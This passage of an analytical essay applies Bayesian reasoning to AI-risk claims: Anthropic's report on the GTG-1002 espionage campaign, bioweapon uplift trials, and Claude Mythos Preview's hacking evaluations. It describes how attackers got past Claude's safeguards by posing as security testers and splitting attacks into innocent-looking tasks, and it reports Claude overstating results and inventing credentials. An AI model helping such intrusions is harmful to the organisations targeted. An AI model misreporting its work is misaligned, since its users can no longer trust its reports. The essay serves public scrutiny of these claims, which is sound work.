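The third report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, appeared on 13 November 2025, about a week after the news of MIT's withdrawal. Anthropic wrote that it had detected the campaign in mid-September and assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, was behind it. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

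Anthropic's full report, published under the same title, describes how the campaign worked. The attackers chose a target and entered it into software they had built. The software split the attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own and gave them to several instances of Claude, which used ordinary open-source hacking tools. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. After a human approved the next step, Claude broke in, collected passwords, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

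Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that humans had intervened at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, but suggested that the case "likely" reflected what was happening with other companies' models. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the announcement, which had put the rate at "thousands of requests per second". At the peak, the attackers had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second,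 so the original figure was hundreds of times too high.

The report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the tools used in an attack or the addresses of the attacker's computers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them so that other defenders can search their own systems for signs of the same attacker. Anthropic also named no victims, published no prompts or logs, and gave no grounds for blaming China, an omission that critics raised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

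Beaumont objected again, this time saying that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing security tools already detected the techniques it described. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called it "marketing guff", in remarks that the AI Incident Database preserves. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often humans had intervened, or how reliable Claude's output had been.

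Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". He based the attribution to China on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and on targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had further evidence he could not disclose. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical details and got no answer, according to a copy of its article on Digitpatrox.

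Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they might have wanted to be seen. The oddity of that choice is weak evidence against the attribution to Chinese state hackers, but her explanation is a guess about motives.

Klein's interview also makes it harder to say what the 80 to 90 per cent measures. He said that building the attack software was the hardest part and that humans had done it, and that a human reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude probed them. In the example above, the human's share of the working time was at most about 14 per cent, but that excludes the weeks or months that building the software may have taken. Klein's own comparison is easier to interpret. He thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, which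 is a large saving in labour but does not imply that Claude ran the campaign alone.

### Repetition and confirmation

All three stories spread quickly. Rosenquist (2025) repeated the ransomware finding and linked to the MIT working paper. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that the figure "isn't theoretical" and came from "comprehensive, real-world data", although the paper had been published without a dataset. TechRadar used the figure in a headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. MIT Sloan's own article was first titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Rosenquist, Sivesind, TechRadar and MIT Sloan were all repeating the same working paper.

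Outlets that repeat a story without checking it, like the disciples of Goldman's guru, add no evidence beyond their source's, however many do so. A reader who started with a credence of 1 per cent and treated the four articles as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would end at 45 per cent. Treating them as a single report would give about 3 per cent.

Journalists who check a story do add evidence. If a newspaper runs every true story of a certain kind but detects and drops half of the false ones, publication has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the story. Readers can look for signs of checking, such as a second witness or a document the reporter has seen. They can also ask what evidence would remain if an article's source were withdrawn. On 2 June 2023, the drone story had no evidence apart from its source.

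News reports can also overstate the claims they repeat. CyberScoop's article began by reporting that the hackers had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. Ars Technica's headline, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), gave only the top of Anthropic's range.

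MITRE, an American non-profit, now lists GTG-1002 in its catalogue of hacking campaigns, which defenders consult. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, cites Anthropic's November report for the techniques it lists, so it is not the official confirmation it looks like. In September 2026 an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News still described the campaign as something Anthropic had reported. No public confirmation from a victim, a government or another security company has turned up, though one may exist.

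Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and shows what confirmation could look like. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, the report included indicators of compromise and cited a separate Microsoft investigation of a campaign linked to Russia. Anthropic's threat team had therefore described at least one campaign that another company had also investigated. In Goldman's terms, that improves the team's track record, which is a modest reason to trust its earlier report more, but it is not evidence about the particulars of GTG-1002.

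### What missing evidence shows

Beaumont thought the lack of indicators "strongly suggests" that Anthropic did not want anyone to challenge its report. The more often accurate reports are published without indicators, the less their absence counts against this one.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. The observation is that the indicators are missing, so its likelihood ratio is

P(missing, given that the claim is true) ÷ P(missing, given that the claim is false)

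Suppose a reader thinks the report is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a true report would omit the indicators 30 per cent of the time, and a false one always would, because there would be none to publish. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lowers the odds that the report is true from 1:1 to 0.3:1, and the reader's credence from 50 to about 23 per cent. Of 200 such reports, half of them true, 30 true ones and 100 false ones would lack indicators, and 30 is about 23 per cent of 130.

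The result depends heavily on the 30 per cent:

| How often a true report would omit the evidence | Credence once the evidence proves to be missing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

The last row covers evidence that nobody would publish even if it existed, for instance because publishing it would be dangerous. Its absence from a report therefore doesn't change the credence.

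The assumption that false reports always lack indicators is also too simple, because a company that exaggerated a real but minor incident would have genuine indicators to publish. If false reports omitted them only 60 per cent of the time, the reader's credence would fall to 33 per cent instead of 23.

The ransomware paper belongs near the top of the table because researchers who had found a sound way to tell which attacks used AI would almost certainly have described it. Readers can't interpret their percentage without it. The drone story belongs near the bottom. An officer who mentions a real military test in a talk would rarely hand out the data, so people could infer little from its absence. They had better reasons for caution, since there was only one witness and the published account was a summary of his talk.

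GTG-1002 is harder to judge. Security companies usually publish indicators, and Anthropic itself did so in September 2026, which suggests that a true report would seldom omit them. But companies that build AI models may have different habits. Martin found OpenAI's reports on misuse less detailed than the September report. Publishing an attacker's addresses also warns the attacker to abandon them. And Anthropic says it shared the indicators privately, which would have been a rash claim if it had none. Both 30 and 60 per cent are defensible estimates of the chance that a true report would omit the indicators.

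The missing indicators would help to show that the break-ins happened, and addresses already linked to Chinese groups would support Anthropic's attribution. But the indicators would reveal little about how much of the work Claude had done, because a network scan leaves similar traces whether a person or a program starts it. Outsiders would need the prompts and logs that Easterly asked for to check the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Without them, even a reader who is sure that the attack took place can withhold belief about the percentage.

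The same calculation applies to the public silence since November 2025. Anthropic wrote that it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, any of which could have confirmed or contradicted the report. If a true report had a 30 per cent chance of drawing a public confirmation by now, and a false one a 40 per cent chance of drawing a public denial, the probability of silence would be 70 per cent for a true report and 60 per cent for a false one. The reader at 23 per cent would move only to 26 per cent. Victims of espionage rarely talk about it, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

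The sceptics who asked for more evidence have therefore been neither vindicated nor refuted, and Card's dismissal of the report as marketing remains unproven. One of the firms that received Anthropic's indicators could help settle part of the dispute by saying publicly that it had found the same attackers in its own records, and Anthropic would not have to publish the indicators. If such a statement had a likelihood ratio of 20, like the independent check in the earlier example, it would raise the reader's credence from 26 to about 88 per cent. It would confirm that the attackers were real, but the estimate of Claude's share of the work would still depend on Anthropic's own logs.

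## Whether chatbots help people make biological weapons

The details that would prove a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon might themselves help an attacker, whereas Anthropic could have published the indicators from its spying report at little risk to the public. Some of the best evidence will therefore stay secret, and often should, so outsiders have to judge the claim without it. They do have several controlled experiments that measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than without it.

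### The warnings of 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in using biology to cause harm require expertise that people can't get from Google or a textbook (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply those steps, and found that existing systems supplied some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued at the same pace, the systems of 2025 or 2026 would supply all of them unless developers added safeguards. Reuters reported that senators from both parties expressed alarm (*US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, 2023).

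Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could check the study that day. Amodei said he was describing it at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. In his testimony, he gave no scores and did not say whether Anthropic had compared chatbot users with people who had only a search engine. He said that officials and researchers the company had briefed found the results disquieting. But they were reacting to Anthropic's own account, so their alarm added little independent evidence.

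The forecast included a date, which Goldman would count in its favour, but it was hard to test because it applied only if developers failed to add safeguards. If no attack came by 2026, Amodei could credit the safeguards, and a sceptic could answer that there had never been any danger. Researchers later avoided this problem by giving volunteers models with the safeguards switched off.

### Experiments that left out the internet

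In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper had argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to open-source, or release for anyone to download and alter. 1a3orn looked for evidence that chatbots give people information they could not easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The second point matters because a chatbot can do little for someone whose main obstacle is getting materials or equipment.

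The experiment that such papers cited most had students question chatbots about how to cause a pandemic. The students got alarming answers, but the researchers had no comparison group using only a search engine. A later experiment, apparently by the same team, also lacked one. If students would get alarming answers whether or not chatbots add anything to a web search, the result is little evidence for or against uplift. 1a3orn argued that research can support a conclusion only if its results could also have counted against it.

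1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best of the evidence and counted them as "more than zero", although outsiders could not see the data behind them. 1a3orn's argument about motives was weaker. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about risks from AI, had funded much of the research, and 1a3orn suggested that it might have wanted studies that would support a ban on open-source models. A commenter on the essay, who worked at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, replied that they had never heard of the foundation asking for work on anything specific. Under Truzzi's rule, the suggestion needed its own evidence. The missing control group was not enough, because careless researchers also leave out control groups.

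Another commenter pointed out that, according to a footnote in the policy paper, existing models were not considered too risky and the main concern was future ones. That correction is fair, but it does not fix the problem with the experiments, which were supposed to be the evidence and tested existing models.

Two studies published in early 2024 compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had the internet alone. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams spend up to seven weeks planning an imaginary attack. Eleven of the teams had a chatbot. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one team with long experience of chatbots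 scored almost double the comparable teams. The RAND researchers concluded that the makeup of a team probably mattered more than access to a chatbot.

In the other study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI reported giving written research tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use its model GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with the model than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Statisticians apply such corrections because 20 tests of a useless treatment will, on average, produce one "significant" result by luck. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only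 that, with no correction. It also argued that a missed danger may be much more harmful than a false alarm, in which case a standard designed to prevent false alarms is a poor one for safety tests.

### A planning trial and a laboratory trial

Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. It had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

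| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53× |

Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure, so a score of 63 per cent does not mean a 63 per cent chance of success. The groups were also very small. But few other developers had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

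Anthropic had also tried a laboratory experiment in 2024, with just eight people and fairly basic procedures. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence that using Claude helped, but the participants without it did surprisingly well. The company said it was helping to pay for a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the forum helped fund. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory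 tasks that stand in for the work of building a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main question was how many people would complete a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

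Almost everyone had expected more. The researchers had planned the trial around one set of success rates, and a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted another:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel's forecast implied about 21 successes in the AI group, five times the actual number. This counts against experts' track record on the subject. The panel also overestimated how many people would succeed without AI, so the result counts against its view of the task as well as its view of AI.

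The other results were more consistent with AI helping. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

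### Reading "no significant difference"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large. When researchers find no significant difference, the treatment may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. Hong and colleagues' main result fits both explanations. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's success rate, that range corresponds to between about one and about 13 successes among the 77 people with AI.

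A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, their trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI had doubled the odds, such a trial would have found no significant difference about 64 per cent of the time.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it does nothing. If it does nothing, a trial with the usual 5 per cent standard will find no significant difference about 95 per cent of the time. Of 200 such trials, 100 with a real doubling and 100 with no effect, about 64 of the first group and 95 of the second would find no significant difference. After such a result, the reader's credence in a doubling should fall from 50 per cent to 64 out of 159, or about 40 per cent. The trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling,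 so by the same reasoning credence in a tripling would fall from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

The researchers got a more sensitive estimate by pooling all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The model gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. Fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it, but the model still estimated an uplift of 1.32 times for that sequence because it also drew on tasks in which many more people succeeded.

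Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished. Researchers who choose a method late can unintentionally pick one that favours the result they want, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned one would. They reported that other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled results. A reader could reasonably conclude that chatbots of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat in the laboratory, but probably did not triple their chances of succeeding at a typical task.

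"AI gives no uplift" is therefore a poor summary of the trial. "AI makes novices 1.4 times as dangerous" is also a poor summary, because the uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no effect, and the participants were mostly undergraduates doing exercises in a laboratory that others had equipped.

### Why a plan is easier to improve than an experiment

Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of marks for a document, and Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is a ratio of success rates at physical tasks, so the two results are compatible. A chatbot can write most of a document itself, but a novice has to carry out the physical tasks, and may follow the chatbot's instructions clumsily or misjudge what is happening.

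Marks for written work can also overstate what people have learned. OpenAI noted in its 2024 study that language models tend to produce long answers full of relevant detail, while people searching the web do not always write down everything they find. Its groups' answers may have differed in completeness partly because some people wrote down less of what they found. Deloitte's marking scheme for the Claude trial is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had the same weakness.

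In the laboratory trial, models often made errors in the hardest planning task, and participants could not always recognise a wrong answer. People with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

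The laboratory trial also had gaps. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate exercises, so nobody had to obtain anything or carry a project through from start to finish. Anthropic's trial covered acquisition, but only on paper. OpenAI concluded from its own study that dangerous information was already easy to find online and that, since biological terrorism is rare, the main obstacle is probably something other than access to information. If so, even a large improvement in planning might change the danger very little. An AI system that helped people overcome that other obstacle could matter a great deal, but neither trial would have detected this kind of help.

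### What trials from 2025 say about later models

Results like these go out of date. The RAND study used models from the summer of 2023 and found no clear difference between plans made with and without them. Two years later, Anthropic used a broadly similar design and found a large difference. Its earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored an uplift of 1.53, well below the figure for Opus 4. The RAND researchers had warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to attackers, so their study did not support lasting reassurance.

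A reader in late 2026 should treat the laboratory trial with the same caution. Poor advice and a lack of hands-on practice both held people back in 2025. Newer models may give better advice, though the lack of practice will probably change more slowly. People are also learning to use AI better, and developers are connecting it to specialised tools. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said he expects people to ask AI agents biological questions, and the agents to use such tools for them. Hong and colleagues wrote that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

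A sensible estimate for newer models would therefore start from the 2025 interval and widen it, mostly upwards. How far is a matter of judgment. Scores on written tests have risen quickly, but the laboratory trial gave reason to doubt that higher scores bring equal gains in laboratory work.

Amodei's forecast covered the period from July 2025 to July 2026. The laboratory trial took place at the start of that period, and the models then available did not supply everything a novice needed, even without safety filters. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of mid-2026. Amodei also predicted only a "substantial risk", which one negative result cannot refute.

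The evidence so far supports people who withheld belief in 2023. 1a3orn was right that the published experiments could not show uplift, and the first two studies with a proper comparison found little or none. But the planning trial and the probable small gains in the laboratory count against the stronger conclusion that chatbots add nothing to a web search.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included tighter security and filters that block certain requests about weapons. The company intends them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons capable of mass harm. But it did not say that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that "clearly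 ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", in a statement quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of Anthropic's evidence. For the planning trial, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to be reassuring. That was reasonable, because each group had only about ten people. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the same marks for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of about 2.9.

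The test was flawed because the trial could not have reached the upper threshold, an uplift of 5, however well Claude performed. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. A high baseline limits the ratio in this way, and the ratio is also unstable when the baseline is low. Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not explain in the card how it calculated that.

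Its other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long biological task that it did by itself, above Anthropic's threshold for concern of 0.80. It scored 0.72 on a second, in the intermediate range. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far short of the 27 that would have worried the company. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections, ASL-2, because it judged that model to be below the level of concern.

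Anthropic is taking a precaution without having concluded that Claude can help people make biological weapons, which can be reasonable when the possible loss is large. A newspaper that reports "Anthropic says Claude can help build bioweapons" is presenting as a finding something the company was unsure about. A sceptic who replies that Anthropic admitted it had no proof is correct, but the company had never claimed to have any.

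The phrase "cannot rule out" still carries some information. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a developer cannot rule out the danger for 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the harmless ones. It would announce "cannot rule out" for 95 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones, so the announcement would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 21. The share of harmless models that get this announcement is likely to grow, because once a model passes every easy test, its developer can no longer use those tests to show that it is safe, even if it is harmless. Anthropic, for example, no longer learned much from one test of virology knowledge, because even its previous model had beaten the human experts.

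In September 2025, Anthropic described the risk as low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledged that its staff debate how large it is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. Outsiders would learn more from a range of estimates from those staff than from the phrase "cannot rule out".

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A company's silence is only weak evidence that it has no proof of a biological danger. If a company with such proof would keep it secret 95 per cent of the time, its silence should lower a reader's credence that the proof exists only from 50 per cent to just under 49. The argument that "if they had proof, they would show us" works for ransomware statistics but not for weapons.

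But a company that says it has secret proof is still offering only its word. Secrecy explains why outsiders cannot see the proof, though it does not make the proof any more likely to be good.

An employee of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, defended the field in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. The employee wrote that biosecurity researchers have often formed their views partly from examples they consider too dangerous to share, and that critics should allow for this. The employee conceded that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong. Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch, because the people best placed to notice them never see the example. The reply to the comment was that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding.

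Researchers can withhold dangerous details, such as a recipe that could be used to kill people, and still publish the rest of a study. The number of participants, the presence of a comparison group and the average scores are almost certainly safe to publish, and several organisations have published them. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and its marking scheme but described its design, its results and how both might mislead. Anthropic did much the same in 2025. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, so that they could not later replace it with a more exciting one.

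Outsiders should therefore do the calculation separately for each missing item. A true claim may lack a published recipe 95 per cent of the time, but a company that had run a sound comparison with internet search would surely mention it more than 5 per cent of the time. If such a company would leave the comparison out half the time, and a company that had run none would never describe one, a reader who was 50 per cent confident that there was a sound comparison should drop to 33 per cent on finding no description. Amodei's 2023 testimony did not describe one. That omission is evidence about the quality of Anthropic's study at the time, and only indirectly about whether AI was dangerous.

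Outside reviewers can examine evidence that is withheld from the public. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and approved it. Each of the two funders had one seat on the board. Anthropic says it shares its complete assessments, including results it withholds from the public, with outside partners who test its models. Those partners could say publicly whether the published summary is fair and whether they would have reached the same decision, without revealing dangerous details.

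The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude for nuclear risks but gives Anthropic only general measures and guidance, because the details are sensitive. Anthropic therefore has to trust the agency's judgment much as the public has to trust Anthropic's, although the agency, unlike Anthropic, does not sell Claude.

The choice of reviewers matters as much as their access. Walsh pointed out that companies that pay for their own studies will always face suspicion, while independent researchers may be unable to get the unreleased or modified models they need. A reviewer who already shares the company's fears may overlook the same mistakes the company does. The commenter who demanded conduct above reproach suggested inviting trusted people who disagree, working with them on the study and paying them for their time.

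## Claude Mythos Preview and the outside checks on its hacking ability

A software flaw is usually safe to describe once the developers have fixed it and users have installed the fix, whereas a recipe for a biological weapon stays dangerous indefinitely. Claims that an AI system can find software flaws should therefore become easier to check over time. Anthropic made several such claims on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Over the following months, a government institute, a rival security company and the maintainers of two widely used programs published evidence about the model.

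### Four claims in one announcement

Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their code before attackers had similar tools.

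Readers tended to accept or reject this as a whole, but it contains at least four claims:

- Mythos Preview finds serious flaws that nobody knew about.
- It turns flaws into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack.
- No other model matches it.
- Releasing it to everyone would be dangerous.

A reader could be nearly certain of the first claim and doubt the fourth. Evidence against the third would not weaken the first two, since a model can be good at something even if other models are too.

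Anthropic put the third claim more cautiously than many of its critics supposed. In the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told defenders that its older model Claude Opus 4.6 and competitors' models were still "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities", though much less effective at creating exploits. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. But the announcement had opened with the thousands of flaws, and much of the later argument was about whether other models could have found them.

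### What outsiders could verify in April

Anthropic described three examples of flaws that maintainers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Anyone with the skill could compare the old and new code to confirm that these flaws were real. Carlini and colleagues volunteered that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit.

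The repaired code could not show how Anthropic had found the flaws. The company said that the model had worked almost entirely without human help, and that the search that found the OpenBSD flaw had taken a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Outsiders had only its word for both claims and for the other flaws, because more than 99 per cent of those had not yet been repaired and Anthropic would not describe the unrepaired ones.

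Anthropic published hashes for some of them instead. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document, or find a second document with the same hash, so Anthropic could later prove that it had held a particular file in April. A hash doesn't show whether the file is any good, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files could be empty. But they promised to publish each file no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's makers. A company with empty files would be unlikely to promise that, so the hashes were modest evidence even before the files were published.

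Anthropic also had contractors check 198 of the model's reports. In 89 per cent of cases, they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model. The company projected that, if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

The most striking exploit figure came from a test on flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A footnote disclosed that the test used a copy of one part of Firefox without the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, and Mozilla had fixed them. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at this task, but it does not mean that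 Mythos Preview broke into an up-to-date Firefox 181 times. Carlini and colleagues said that it had got through a browser's sandbox in a separate case, for which they published only hashes.

### A simulated attack without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, ran its own tests of the model's hacking ability, so it was unlikely to repeat Anthropic's mistakes. AISI published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

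Some of the tests were single tasks in which a model had to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, its lead on the single tasks was small. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored about as well at several levels of difficulty.

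The difference was clearer in a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The test has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

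The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Newspapers that reported that the model could take over corporate networks left out these conditions, which made the result possible.

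Ten runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence interval. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 runs, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Even if the two versions were equally good, chance could produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gave better evidence of improvement. No model had completed it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 runs.

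AISI's tests support the second claim, that the model can carry out attacks, for a particular kind of target. They are weaker evidence for the first claim, because breaking into a network built to be vulnerable differs from finding an unknown flaw in software that experts have studied for decades. On the third claim, the newer version did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it may not stay far ahead for long. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models could manage was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" that trend, so a competitor's model was also well ahead of AISI's expectations within about a month of Anthropic's announcement.

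### Small models that recognised the same flaws

The most widely cited rebuttal came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported that small, cheap models had "recovered much of the same analysis" when he tested them on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight models recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as sound.

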